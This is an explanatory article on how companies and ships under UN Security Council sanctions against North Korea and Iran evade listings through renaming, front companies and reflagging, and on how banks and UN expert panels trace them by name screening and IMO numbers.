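# Renaming and Front Companies as Evasion of UN Security Council Sanctions Lists

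## How a UN designation works and what a list entry contains

The United Nations Security Council keeps lists of people, companies and ships under sanctions. Adding a name to one of these lists is called a designation, or listing. Two of the lists, the 1718 List for North Korea and the 1737 List for Iran, grew out of nuclear disputes in 2006 and are named after the resolutions that created them. Banks, customs officers and exporters check names against the lists, so a listed company has a reason to trade under another name.

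A sanctioned company can change its name or work through a front company, a firm that appears independent but does business for a hidden principal. Tanchon Commercial Bank, which handles the money for North Korean arms sales, was formerly called Changgwang Credit Bank, and DCB Finance Limited of the British Virgin Islands was a front company for Daedong Credit Bank of Pyongyang, according to the UN Security Council's *The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1718 (2006)* (June 2023 copy). A shell company is a registered company with little or no business of its own, often used only to hold an asset or an account. The Irano Hind Shipping Company, an Iranian firm under UN sanctions, owned five companies that appeared to run no ships and shared one address, according to the UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution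 1929* (2012).

### Why a listing binds every state

A listing gets its legal force from the UN Charter. In Article 25, member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Article 41 lets the Council order measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade and finance. States must do what the Council "decides" they shall do, such as freeze a listed company's assets, but lawyers generally read "calls upon" as a request. In Resolution 1929 of 2010, on Iran, the Council called upon states to inspect Iranian cargo and decided that they were to refuse fuel to Iranian ships if they had reasonable grounds to suspect the ships were carrying prohibited cargo.

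A resolution binds governments, but a bank answers to the law of the country where it operates, so each state has to give the list effect in its own law. The methods differ. The Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago (2023) keeps a national copy of the 1718 List, with columns beside each name for a claim number and the date of an order. The Government of Pakistan (2024) issued a consolidated order that sets out what the resolutions require of every state, including closing the representative offices of listed entities and barring them from joint ventures. Britain keeps its own list and updates it to match the UN's. After the UN amended one North Korean entry on 13 November 2026, Britain made the matching change on 17 November, according to *OFSI updates its Democratic People's Republic of Korea sanctions listings* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026), a post on a sanctions-compliance blog.

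### The committee and the panel

The Security Council can put names on a sanctions list by writing them into the annex of a resolution, or a sanctions committee can add them. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee and it decides by consensus, so any member can block a name, whereas only the five permanent members have a veto in the Council itself. Committees do much of their work in writing through a no-objection procedure, in which the chair circulates a proposal and it passes unless a member objects before the deadline. Néstor Osorio, the Colombian ambassador who chaired the committee for Iran, told the Council in June 2012 that his committee had held one round of informal consultations in nearly three months and had done the rest of its work through this procedure and informal exchanges.

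For North Korea, the original grounds for listing were involvement in the country's nuclear, missile and other weapons programmes, and later resolutions added helping others to evade the sanctions. The committee also looks into alleged violations and rules on requests for exemptions. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018) records seven rounds of informal consultations that year, 358 communications to 132 states and other parties, and 80 individuals and 75 entities on the list at the end of the year.

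A Panel of Experts did the investigating. The Secretary-General appointed its members for their knowledge of fields such as customs, finance, shipping and missile technology. The Iran and North Korea panels eventually had eight members each. A panel worked under its committee's direction but reached its findings independently. It had no power to search premises or compel testimony, so it wrote letters (the North Korea panel sent 387 in 2018), visited governments, inspected seized cargo and bought commercial shipping data. In the year to June 2012, the Iran panel consulted 26 states, investigated four reported violations and recommended that the committee list two entities connected with arms shipments.

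A panel could only recommend adding a name. Only the committee or the Council could add it, and either could ignore a recommendation or adopt part of it. The Iran panel closed in January 2016 under the nuclear deal, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel in 2024, as VOA's *Financial crime watchdog keeps North Korea on blacklist, urges countermeasures* reports.

### What an asset freeze requires

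Resolution 1718 requires every state to immediately freeze the funds, other financial assets and economic resources on its territory that a listed party owns or controls. A listed company still owns its frozen money or buildings but cannot use them. States must also prevent anyone on their territory from making funds or economic resources available to the listed party. This second duty covers exports, because goods such as pumps count as economic resources. The resolution allows exemptions for basic expenses such as food, rent and legal fees.

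The 2012 Iran panel said that to enforce an asset freeze, a government needs ways to identify and freeze assets and monitor transactions, along with close communication between regulators and private firms. Only a few states reported freezing anything under the Iran resolutions, though the panel learned of one that had frozen assets of Irano Hind. Most said there had been nothing on their territory to freeze. The panel suggested that some may have lacked the necessary mechanisms or acted too slowly to stop the money leaving. States would also have reported nothing to freeze if the assets were in a bank under a name they did not recognize.

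Banks have their own reasons to take the lists seriously. In February 2012 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, issued a standard on financial sanctions against weapons proliferation. It periodically reviews whether countries meet its standards. Many banks also told the Iran panel that they worried less about breaching UN sanctions than about the penalties attached to unilateral ones, which single governments or blocs impose. Most of these banks screened customers against the rules of every jurisdiction where they worked. Some had given up Iranian business altogether after concluding that proper checks cost more than the business was worth.

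### One entry, field by field

Mansudae Overseas Project Group of Companies is a North Korean enterprise that builds statues and monuments for foreign clients. The Council listed it in August 2017. The entry below includes the latest amendment. It comes from the UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026), and its last field is summarized.

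| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Reference number | KPe.050 |
| Name | Mansudae Overseas Project Group of Companies |
| A.k.a. (also known as) | Mansudae Art Studio |
| F.k.a. (formerly known as) | na |
| Address | Yanggakdo International Hotel, Pyongyang |
| Listed on | 5 August 2017; amendments on 26 July 2022 and 13 November 2026 |
| Other information | Sent workers abroad for construction, including statues and monuments, to earn revenue for the government or the ruling party; reported to do business in fifteen countries of Africa, Asia and the Middle East |

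In the reference number KPe.050, "KP" is the international country code for North Korea, "e" marks an entity (individuals have an "i") and "050" is a serial number. This number stays the same when the committee rewrites the rest of the entry, so British and Trinidadian officials can be sure they mean the same party. The number identifies only the list entry, so it will not appear on Mansudae's invoices.

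The a.k.a. field holds other names the party uses now, and the f.k.a. field holds its former names. "Na" means that the committee has recorded no such name, though one may exist. Former names are rare on the 1718 List. Of the first 50 entity entries in the June 2023 copy, two have a former name, and 17 have neither a former name nor an alias. The committee does use the f.k.a. field when it learns of a change. In March 2024 it put the new name of North Korea's defence ministry at the head of entry KPe.054 and moved the old one, Ministry of the People's Armed Forces, to f.k.a., according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2024).

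The entry gives Mansudae's address as a hotel in Pyongyang, which is of little help to a bank in Luanda or Windhoek. The last field lists fifteen countries, but the entry gives no local address, registration number or bank account for any of them. According to OpenSanctions, a database that merges sanctions lists with other records, the North Korea panel's February 2017 report had recommended listing "all Mansudae operations and subsidiary branches world-wide" and two affiliated entities by name. The entry has one name and one alias. It also lacks the name in Korean script, which OpenSanctions supplies along with the short form "MOP".

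The dates show when the party came under sanctions and when the committee last amended the entry. "Other information" is a free-text field that mostly gives the reasons for the listing. In some entries it also contains the most useful identifiers on the list, such as a Hong Kong company registration number for Leader (Hong Kong) International, a bank code in the SWIFT payment-messaging network for Daedong Credit Bank, and telephone numbers and e-mail addresses for several trading firms. Mansudae's entry has none of these.

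### How a bank or exporter screens a name

Screening starts from a name on an account application, a payment message or an order form. Large banks mostly buy their screening software, as the 2012 Iran panel found. The software first drops capitals, punctuation and endings like "Co., Ltd.", then looks for exact matches among the names, aliases and former names on every list the bank uses, and then for near matches. One common measure is edit distance, the number of single letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one word into another. Changing Ryonha to Ryenha takes one edit, and changing it to Yunha takes two. The software turns the distance into a score and sends any match above the bank's chosen threshold to a human reviewer, who compares addresses, birth dates or registration numbers and then either clears the customer or freezes the account and reports it. A careful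 exporter screens the buyer and the final user of the goods in the same way.

Near matching is essential for Korean names because several systems for writing Korean in Latin letters are in use at once. The first consonant of Daedong lies somewhere between an English d and t, so Daedong Credit Bank is also Taedong Credit Bank. Northerners keep an initial r that southerners drop, so Korea Ryonbong General Corporation has the alias Yonbong. One system uses apostrophes, so the official Ri Pyong Chul is also Ri Pyo'ng-ch'o'l. The entry for Korea Ryonha Machinery Joint Venture Corporation has fifteen aliases, most of which are spelling variants. Persian script normally leaves out short vowels, which the transcriber has to supply, so Hossein and Hussein are the same name. One Persian consonant can also be written as q, gh or k.

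Translated names are harder to match than variant spellings. The 2012 panel discussed an Iranian conglomerate known as both the Foundation of the Oppressed and Bonyad-e Mostazafan, and North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank is also called Mooyokbank. Comparing letters cannot match either pair, so someone who knows both names has to record them.

Loosening the threshold for a name match catches more spellings but also more innocent people and firms. Fifteen of the first 50 entity names on the 1718 List contain the word "Trading", and an alias such as Leader International Trading Limited could belong to many honest firms. The reviewer then depends on the other fields, which may be missing. The Iran panel reported in 2012 that a lack of identifying detail often complicated screening against individuals on the UN lists. For example, the 1718 List entry for Hwang Sok-hwa, a North Korean atomic energy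 official, has no birth date, passport number, alias or address. Some company entries have just as little detail, such as the one for Korea Kumryong Trading Corporation, which has only a name, a listing date and a sentence or two of reasons.

Near matching finds variants of a listed name but cannot find a wholly new one. Turning Tanchon into Changgwang takes seven changes, as many as Tanchon has letters, and a threshold loose enough to match those two would match almost any pair of words. Only the f.k.a. field connects them. The same problem arises with Kumryong, a name that the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation (KOMID), the country's main arms dealer, used for buying goods. The committee had listed KOMID years earlier. The two full names share "Korea", "Trading" and "Corporation", but so do many others, and a sensible program gives such words almost no weight.

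The resolutions also cover parties that act for a listed company and firms that it owns or controls, even if the list does not name them. Anything KOMID bought as Kumryong therefore fell under the sanctions from April 2009, when the committee listed KOMID. But the list did not include the name Kumryong until January 2013, so banks' screening software could not match it before then.

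## Renaming, reflagging and re-registering ships

Changes of identity are easier to trace for merchant ships than for companies. A shipowner has to register each new name, flag or owner, and commercial databases keep the old records, whereas a trading firm can put another name on its invoices without telling anyone abroad. The expert panels could therefore count the changes in two fleets, Iran's between 2008 and 2012 and North Korea's in 2014.

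### Owners, managers and flags

Several companies can own or run a single ship. The registered owner is the company named on the ship's register, and the beneficial owner is the party that ultimately owns and profits from the ship. An operator finds the cargoes and plans the voyages, while a technical manager looks after repairs, crew and safety. The ship flies the flag of the country that registers it, and that country issues its certificates.

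To give a ship a new identity, the owner first sets up a company, often solely to hold that ship, and transfers the ship to it. The new company applies to the ship's existing registry or another country's for a certificate in the ship's new name. It then appoints a manager, whose name goes on the safety papers, and the crew paints over the old name. The same people can continue to give the crew its orders throughout these changes.

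The owner needs people who know the procedures. The 2012 report of the UN Panel of Experts on Iran mentions registration brokers, law firms and corporate-services companies. One government told that panel that such a firm had apparently supplied bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, so the company's register does not show who owns it. North Korea used diplomats at its London embassy to send the changes for its ships to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, according to the early 2015 report of the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea, *Note by the President of the Security Council*.

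Some countries register ships for foreign owners who have little other connection with them, an arrangement known as a flag of convenience. The North Korea panel listed fifteen ships that might be working for North Korea under such flags in 2014, eight of them Cambodian and the rest from Mongolia, Sierra Leone, Kiribati and Panama. A foreign flag lets a North Korean operator into ports and waters closed to North Korean ships, such as those of South Korea, which barred them in 2010 after the sinking of one of its naval vessels, the Cheonan. It also makes an inspection less likely, since port officials single out North Korean ships as high risk. North Korea has hired out its own flag as well. Its maritime administration contracted to let an Egyptian company use it for six months, and the tanker Morning Glory was flying it in March 2014 when it was intercepted near Cyprus with an illicit cargo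 of Libyan oil. North Korea denied responsibility and revoked the flag.

When a ship arrives, port officials can see the name on its hull, its flag, and certificates that show the registered owner and the manager but not normally the beneficial owner. Inspectors who go on board sometimes find information that is missing from shipping databases. Between 2010 and August 2014, foreign inspectors recorded Ocean Maritime Management, a North Korean shipping company, as owner or operator of the freighter Mu Du Bong, although the IMO database listed another company as its owner.

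Renaming a ship does little to help it get cover from an insurer that refuses business with its whole country. Two large insurers told the Iran panel that, like some of the banks, they turned down almost all business connected with Iran. Many protection and indemnity clubs, the associations through which shipowners insure one another against third-party claims, had stopped covering Iranian ships because of unilateral sanctions. The North Korean fleet had a domestic insurer, the Korea Shipowners' Protection and Indemnity Association, which covered the Mu Du Bong both before and after the UN listed the company that controlled the ship. After it ran onto a reef off Mexico in July 2014, the company's representative in Bangkok obtained insurance papers with false issue dates that extended the cover to grounding.

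### The number that stays with the hull

The panels could follow ships through all of this because a ship keeps its seven-digit IMO number for life, through any change of name, flag, owner or type. No other ship ever gets the same number. IMO introduced the scheme in 1987, partly to prevent maritime fraud. It covers engine-driven, sea-going merchant ships of 100 gross tons and above, with exceptions such as wooden ships and pleasure yachts. A ship gets its number when the shipyard lays the keel. IMO describes the number as belonging to the part of the hull around the machinery, so a ship lengthened with a new section keeps it.

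The IMO ship identification number scheme became mandatory on 1 January 1996 through an amendment to the main international convention on safety at sea, according to a later IMO resolution. Owners must mark the number permanently in a visible place on the hull or superstructure and display it inside the ship, according to Maritimafrica's *The IMO Ship Identification Number Scheme*. The number also appears on the ship's certificates. IMO (1987) recommended adding it to the Suez and Panama tonnage certificates, which would let canal staff see it too.

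The seventh digit of a ship's IMO number is a check on the other six. It should equal the last digit of the total when the first six digits are multiplied by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 in turn and the results are added. For the North Korean freighter Chong Chon Gang, number 7937317, the total is 49 + 54 + 15 + 28 + 9 + 2 = 157, which ends in 7, so the number is well formed. Most single-digit typing errors fail this test, so a port clerk can catch them without looking anything up. Names have no such check, and Korean ones have many spellings. The North Korea panel called one ship both Am Nok Gang and Ap Rok Gang, and only the number, 8132835, shows that they are the same vessel.

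Shipping companies have IMO numbers too. According to a notice by the shipping registry of the Republic of the Marshall Islands (2018), a scheme that dates from 2004 and took full effect in 2009 gives a permanent number to each registered owner and managing company. These numbers are much less useful against evasion than ships' numbers, because an owner can get a new one by setting up another company. When the North Korean ship Hwang Gum San 2 became the Hui Chon in 2014, its registered owner's number changed from 5701481 to 5817812, while the ship's own number remained 8405270.

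### Iran's national shipping line

Resolution 1803 of March 2008 was the first to mention the Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines (IRISL), Iran's national maritime carrier, and called on states to be vigilant over its activities. In June 2010 Resolution 1929 added three companies connected with IRISL to the UN list, but not IRISL itself. The three were Irano Hind Shipping Company, IRISL Benelux NV and South Shipping Line Iran. States only had to make their firms exercise vigilance in dealing with IRISL, and only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the business could contribute to Iran's nuclear or missile work. The resolution also asked states to tell the sanctions committee when IRISL transferred business to other companies or when ships were renamed or re-registered.

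When the Council adopted Resolution 1803, IRISL was the beneficial owner of more than 110 ships, most of which had "Iran" in their names. IRISL then began moving ships to two related firms, Hafiz Darya Shipping Company and Sapid Shipping Company. The UN Panel of Experts used commercial shipping data and information from governments to count the following changes to the ships of the three companies and their affiliates up to April 2012.

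| What changed | Count |
|---|---|
| Registered or beneficial owner, March 2008 to June 2010 | More than 110 changes |
| Registered or beneficial owner, after June 2010 | More than 110 further changes |
| Name, since March 2008 | More than 150 changes |
| Flag, since March 2008 | More than 90 ships |
| "Iran" still in the name on 28 April 2012 | Fewer than 10 of more than 130 ships |

There were more name changes than ships, so some ships must have changed names at least twice. Some of the larger container ships changed name, flag and owner at once. About a quarter of the flag changes came in the last three months of the count. From February 2012, twelve Sapid and Irano Hind ships moved to the flag of one Latin American state, and from March, eleven ships from the various companies moved to the flags of two African states. The panel could not confirm who now owned some of them.

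By the end of April 2012, IRISL was still the beneficial owner of 50 ships, but it held only 14 in its own name, and 14 subsidiaries held the other 36. Hafiz Darya had eight ships spread across seven companies, and Sapid had 47 across 39. About 75 companies operated the whole fleet of more than 130 ships, and most of them ran only one or a few. Shipping industry representatives told the panel that such an arrangement was uncommon, especially among major lines.

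Management was far more concentrated than ownership. One Iranian firm, Rahbaran Omid Darya Ship Management Company, operated more than 60 of the ships, and another, Soroush Sarzamin Asatir Ship Management Company, was technical manager of more than 50. An investigator who sorted the database by operator or manager instead of owner would have found much of the fleet grouped together.

The European Union put IRISL on its own sanctions list on 26 July 2010. The copy of the entry on EU Monitor, a site that republishes EU documents, includes the IMO numbers of 22 ships, including 9051624. Two years later, a table by Iran Watch (2012), a website on Iran's weapons programmes, listed the ship with that number as the Abba, formerly the Iran Matin. Its registered owner was now Kalan Kish Shipping Company, its operator was Sapid, and it still flew the Iranian flag. Someone checking the names Abba and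 Kalan Kish against the UN list would have found nothing, but the IMO number in the EU entry links the ship to IRISL. Another ship in the table, the Aali, had moved from the Maltese flag to the Moldovan and belonged to Andulena Corp. Its operator was also Sapid, and its manager was Rahbaran Omid Darya.

It is unclear how much of this was evasion of UN sanctions. The panel said that the changes were "not in themselves illegal". Any owner may sell or rename a ship, and shipowners with nothing to hide also put ships in separate companies so that a claim against one cannot reach the rest. IRISL also had reasons to hide its ships from the United States and the EU. The United States had blacklisted the whole line, and in July 2012 it updated the identifying details of 57 affiliated ships, according to the US Treasury's *Increasing Sanctions Against Iran* (2012). The EU listing came only weeks after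 Resolution 1929, so the panel's counts cannot separate the effects of the two. The American and European measures were probably the stronger reason to rename, since the UN asked only for vigilance over most of the fleet.

The panel concluded that the changes went beyond standard business practice and were "suited to obscuring the identity of vessels". It had no case of prohibited cargo on a ship, and no state reported a maritime violation in the year to June 2012, though the panel thought it likely that such shipments were continuing. A year earlier, the UN Panel of Experts (2011) had recommended that the Council seek more information on Hafiz Darya and Sapid with a view to listing them. In June 2012 the only IRISL companies on the UN list were still the original three.

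### Irano Hind

The freeze clearly applied to Irano Hind and to any company it owned. The 2012 panel nevertheless found that Irano Hind had controlled at least seven ships since its listing, three crude oil tankers and four bulk carriers, and that all of them appeared to be still trading. Seven companies held one ship each, and a government website apparently marked all seven companies as subject to UN and EU sanctions.

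In April 2012 the three tankers switched from the Maltese flag to the flag of Bolivia, which is landlocked. The director of the Bolivian registry said he would cancel the registration of any ship in breach of sanctions. Two container ships had left the Irano Hind fleet before Resolution 1929. Their registration passed to other owners in one country and their beneficial ownership to an owner in another. They were sailing mostly in Europe and South America.

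The panel gave four possible reasons why no one had stopped the ships. Some states may not have read the resolutions as requiring them to detain a listed company's ship. States may have interpreted phrases such as "owned or controlled" differently. They may have lacked the legal grounds to act, or been unable to tell that a ship in their waters was Irano Hind's. A persistent identifier helps only with the last of these. The panel recommended continued monitoring of IMO numbers, and suggested that port authorities, who already collect them from arriving ships, pass them to the officials responsible for sanctions. Its successors were still tracking the ships the next year, and the UN Panel of Experts (2013) report has an annex on Irano Hind's changes of name, owner and flag.

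### Ocean Maritime Management

In July 2013 Panama stopped the Chong Chon Gang as it was travelling from Cuba to North Korea through the Panama Canal. VOA reported that the ship was carrying Soviet-era fighter jets, missiles and ammunition under a cargo of sugar. Its operator, Ocean Maritime Management Company (OMM), had played a key role in arranging the shipment, and the sanctions committee listed it on 28 July 2014. OMM was then the largest shipping enterprise under North Korea's transport ministry and had owned or operated at least 35 ships over the previous decade.

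The UN Panel of Experts found that OMM controlled 14 active ships on the day of its listing. By 10 December 2014, 13 of them had new names, new registered owners and new managers. Each had gone to a separate company, whose name usually included the ship's new name. The table combines the panel's record with the findings of the UN Panel of Experts (2016) a year later. All renaming and incorporation dates are in 2014.

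| IMO number | Name when OMM was listed | New name | Renamed | New owner incorporated | Status in 2016 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8606173 | Ryong Gun Bong | Chol Ryong | 1 August | 18 June | In service |
| 7632955 | Pho Thae | Myong San 1 | 1 August | 30 July | Broken up, 22 August 2014 |
| 8018912 | Jon Jin 2 | Ryong Rim | 1 September | 13 August | Uncertain |
| 8330815 | O Un Chong Nyon Ho | Hu Chang | 1 September | 16 August | In service |
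| 8829593 | Pi Ryu Gang | Kang Gye | 1 September | 6 September | In service |
| 8829555 | Po Thong Gang | O Rang | 1 September | 10 September | In service |
| 7937317 | Chong Chon Gang | Tong Hung San | 1 October | 12 June | In service |
| 8132835 | Am Nok Gang | Tae Ryong Gang | 1 October | 2 July | Broken up, 24 March 2015 |
| 8405270 | Hwang Gum San 2 | Hui Chon | 1 October | 5 August | In service |
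| 7640378 | Ryong Gang 2 | Tan Chon | 1 October | 11 August | In service |
| 8819017 | Rak Won 2 | Se Pho | 1 October | 27 August | Inactive |
| 8018900 | Hyok Sin 2 | Ji Hye San | 1 October | 31 August | Inactive |
| 8133530 | Jang Ja San Chong Nyon Ho | Song Jin | 1 October | 1 September | In service |
| 8328197 | Mu Du Bong | Not renamed | – | – | Detained in Mexico |

Every new name is dated the first of a month, probably because of how the database records name changes. That would explain why two ships appear to have been renamed a few days before their new owners existed. The Pho Thae got a new name and owner only three weeks before it was broken up. The 2016 panel considered that the transactions involved in scrapping an OMM ship would themselves evade the financial sanctions.

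Some of the preparation came before the listing. Three of the new owners, including the one that took over the Chong Chon Gang, were incorporated in June or early July 2014. All four new managers were incorporated between 30 April and 30 June, and two of them, Haejin Ship Management and Yongjin Ship Management, together took on 11 of the 13 ships. OMM had good reason to expect a listing after the seizure in Panama, and the panel observed that listed companies adopt new aliases pre-emptively. Still, the incorporation dates alone do not establish why these companies were set up.

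The company numbers are also evidence that someone planned the changes as a batch. Haejin, Cholryong Shipping, Yongjin, Myongsan Marine and Taeryonggang Shipping have the IMO numbers 5814866, 5814870, 5814883, 5814897 and 5814906. The last digit of a company number is a check digit, and without it the five numbers are consecutive. The companies were incorporated on dates from 30 April to 30 July, so they probably applied for their numbers together, right after the listing.

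OMM and three sister companies had already been passing the roles of owner, operator and manager among themselves since 1999, after two reports of illegal cargo. Several ships changed their registrations at the same time in October 2006, the month of North Korea's first nuclear test.

The new names could also produce misleading matches in screening software. The only distinctive word in the name of Tanchon Shipping Company, the new owner of the Tan Chon, also appears in the name of Tanchon Commercial Bank, which was already on the UN list. A bank's software might well stop a payment to the shipping company because of this resemblance. The reviewer would then compare the details, see that the two were different companies, and release the payment without coming across OMM.

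Leo Byrne, an analyst at the news service NK News, alerted the UN to the movements of OMM's fleet in October 2014, according to *UN targets North Korean firm* on the shipping news site Splash247. The panel's records list new names, owners and managers for the 13 ships, and the 2016 report still describes OMM's declining fleet as flying the North Korean flag. These records do not support Splash247's statement that the ships had changed flags as well as names.

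### Ships in port

Governments must freeze listed ships in their ports. Between the listing and the panel's report, 12 of the 14 ships stayed in, visited or were sighted near foreign ports. Inspectors boarded six of them for routine safety checks. The panel knew of no state that had frozen any.

Ordinary creditors managed to stop ships. Mexico held the Mu Du Bong over payment for the environmental damage it caused when it ran aground, and Mexican authorities told the panel they would wait for its report before deciding what to do next. The panel had gathered evidence that the ship was OMM's, including a May 2014 contract naming OMM as its manager and operator.

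The 2016 report describes a second case, which involved foreign-flagged ships that OMM's Hong Kong partner, Mirae Shipping, had chartered. Mirae failed to pay, and in August and September 2014 the shipowners and their lenders asked Chinese maritime courts to arrest several ships. North Korea responded by detaining claimants' ships in its own ports on a pretext of tax evasion, and its transport ministry then negotiated a package deal on OMM's behalf. In December 2014, less than five months after OMM was listed, both sides released their ships, Mirae escaped its debts, and a North Korean company got one of the claimants' ships for nothing.

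### The 34 companies

The North Korea panel asked the committee to update the OMM entry by adding a list of 34 companies, each with its IMO company number. Thirteen were the new registered owners and three were new management companies. Another 14 were the ships' earlier owners (in the Mu Du Bong's case, the current one), and the remaining four had other ties to the fleet. The panel considered the companies already subject to the freeze because they had worked for OMM or helped it evade sanctions, although VOA described the request as a proposal for new sanctions on 34 shell companies. The addition would have given banks and ports names and numbers to look for. The panel also asked the committee to state explicitly that a ship counts as an asset and that the freeze applied to all 14 ships.

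The committee never added the 34 companies to OMM's entry. A copy of the UN list from October 2025, in Lursoft's *OCEAN MARITIME MANAGEMENT COMPANY, LIMITED (OMM)*, has four names for OMM. OpenSanctions records the other names as East Sea Shipping Company, Korea Mirae Shipping and Haeyang Crew Management Company. The panel had proposed the first as an alias in 2015. OpenSanctions traces the Mirae alias to a committee amendment in 2022, eight years after the listing. The IMO number in the UN entry, 1790183, is OMM's own company number, which no longer appeared beside any of the renamed ships once other companies had taken over as owners and managers. Britain's entry for OMM, which Lursoft also copies, is more practical because it identifies the ships by IMO number and puts former names in brackets, as in "Chol Ryong (Ryong Gun Bong) 8606173".

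The Council later listed ships by IMO number. The committee's June 2017 list, as circulated by Panama's banking regulator, the Superintendencia de Bancos de Panamá, gives three successive names for ship 8606173, which are Ryong Gun Bong, Chol Ryong and Pukchong 33. If the committee had only added the 34 companies in 2015, its list would have named the owner of the Chol Ryong, but the ship would since have taken another name.

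### What the number cannot show

An IMO number proves that two names belong to one hull, but identifying who controls the ship requires other evidence. The 2015 panel missed one of OMM's ships, the Wang Jae San 2 (IMO number 9041552), which was renamed the Hoe Ryong in October 2014. The 2016 panel added it to the fleet as a fifteenth ship because inspectors had recorded OMM as its operator in August 2014 and official records still named OMM as its owner.

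A ship can also broadcast a false identity. Most large merchant ships have to transmit their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System. The signal from the Ryong Rim, formerly the Jon Jin 2, contained data from unrelated ships, so the 2016 panel marked its status as uncertain. Other crews seem to have switched the transmitter off. The 2015 panel commissioned a study of 100 ships' movements between 2008 and 2014, which found transmission gaps of up to 2,500 nautical miles. Technical faults cause many gaps, but the study concluded that repeated gaps over such distances raised serious concerns that crews were deliberately not transmitting. One foreign-flagged ship that had called at the North Korean port of Nampo made seven voyages of more than 1,000 nautical miles in 2014 without a signal, in areas of good reception. To check a ship's true number in such cases,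 someone has to read it off the hull or the certificates.

Foreign-flagged ships were even harder to link to OMM, since the company might never have appeared in their registration history. The 2016 report lists 13 such ships with connections to OMM, two of them still under investigation. The panel relied on court papers, information from governments, and what inspectors found on board. The crews had the same structure as those on OMM's North Korean ships, including a political secretary on the crew list, and portraits of North Korea's leaders hung in the captain's cabin.

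## Renamed companies, front companies and agents abroad

Trading companies have no equivalent of a ship's IMO number, so the expert panels connected them by comparing telephone numbers, office addresses, letterheads and signatures, and by looking for people who appeared in more than one firm. These links are less certain than a match by IMO number, and several of the people named in the panels' reports denied the connections.

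### Yas Air

On 19 March 2011 Turkish officials searched a cargo plane flying from Iran to Syria for the Iranian cargo airline Yas Air. They seized 60 assault rifles, 14 machine guns and 1,848 mortar shells, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2012). Turkey had ordered the plane to land for a technical stop because of a series of flight plans from the airline and information from another state. On the boxes of mortar shells, someone had crudely tried to cross out the word "Sepah", a short name for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The labels looked identical to those in an earlier Israeli seizure.

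The panel gave the airline's former name as Pars Aviation Services Company, which the Security Council had put on the Iran list in 2007. This raised the question of whether the old listing was enough or the committee needed to make a new one because of the seizure. A change of name does not in itself end a freeze, because the company remains the same legal person. If the two names belonged to one company, the committee could have added "Yas Air" to the existing entry. A new entry would give states fresh grounds to act against the airline, but it might also lead a bank to think that dealing with Yas Air had been lawful until then.

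The committee listed Yas Air separately on 20 December 2012, 21 months after the seizure. Its account of the company differed from the panel's. According to the United Nations' *Security Council 1737 Committee Adds New Entries to Consolidated List* (2012), Yas Air was the new name of Pars Air, a company that "was owned by" Pars Aviation Services. On this account, the freeze already covered the airline if Pars Aviation, which was already listed, still owned it. A bank would have had to identify the owner to know this, and the committee's past tense leaves it unclear whether the ownership had continued.

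The European Union had listed the airline under its new name on 1 December 2011 and the United States on 27 March 2012, according to Iran Watch's *Yas Air* (2012). For more than a year, a bank could have matched the name Yas Air against the EU list but not the UN list. Near matching would have helped little, because Yas is two letter changes away from Pars but also from many other short words.

### Aliases, translations and successors

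The committee recorded much of what it learned about the business of KOMID, the North Korean arms dealer that also used the name Kumryong, in separate entries. In May 2012 it listed Korea Heungjin Trading Company, which KOMID uses for trading, and Green Pine Associated Corporation. According to the reasons for listing copied in OpenSanctions' *Green Pine Associated Corporation*, Green Pine had taken over many of KOMID's activities and was responsible for about half of North Korea's arms exports.

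KOMID continued to operate, so Green Pine was not simply KOMID under another name. KOMID was still sending money to another North Korean arms seller in 2015. The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea traced the travels of ten reported KOMID officials between 2012 and 2016 and found that four lived in Syria, two in Iran and two in Egypt. A list entry has no field for a successor, so the committee could mention the transfer of business to Green Pine only in the free text, which name-matching programs do not normally use.

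Green Pine had many names of its own. The Isle of Man Government gave several of them in a notice issued in January 2012, months before the UN listing. One is Chongsong Yonhap, which is Korean for Green Pine Associated. Others, such as General Precious Metal Complex, Myong Dae Company and Twin Dragon Trading, do not resemble the main name. The UN entry has further aliases, and the North Korea panel found that companies abroad were using variants of them.

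| Alias on the UN list | Variant in use | Where the panel found it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Resources Development and Investment Corporation (NDIC) | The Korean company name in Chinese characters | Beijing business register |
| Natural Resources Development and Investment Corporation | National Resources Development and Investment Corporation (NRDIC) | Attempted joint venture to mine in North Korea |
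| Ku'mhaeryong Company | King Helong, from the Chinese pronunciation of the same characters | Beijing and Hong Kong business registers |
| Saeingpi'l Company | Saeng Pil Trading Corporation | Sales brochure and a diplomatic note in Cairo |

The sanctions list also included NDIC's Korean name in Latin letters, Chosun Chawo'n Kaebal T'uja Hoesa. The Chinese register showed an active Beijing office, licensed until 2031, whose name in Chinese characters is pronounced that way in Korean. A clerk comparing the register with the list would have needed to know Korean to see the match. The office had hidden very little, though the Chinese government told the panel that the office's relationship with Green Pine was unknown.

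In August 2012, three months after its listing, NDIC also set up a joint venture with a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. An Australian company then announced on the Australian Securities Exchange that it intended to acquire a sublicence from the venture to mine in North Korea. The exchange took action and the company cancelled the deal in September 2014, before any mining had begun. At home, NDIC operated openly. In 2015 it took part in the Pyongyang International Trade Fair, where other listed companies had also exhibited under their own names.

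An alias can reach the list years after a company starts using it, as happened with Namchongang Trading Corporation. The committee listed Namchongang in July 2009 for buying equipment for the nuclear programme, including vacuum pumps of Japanese origin. Its alias Namhung Trading Corporation was added in March 2016, but a Beijing office of Namhung had been on the Chinese business register since October 2005. The Chinese authorities had revoked the office's licence in 2012, so it could no longer legally use the name when the alias was listed. By then the company's representative, Kang Mun Kil, was also running a company called Taeryonggang in Dalian, as Chinese newspapers had reported in August 2013.

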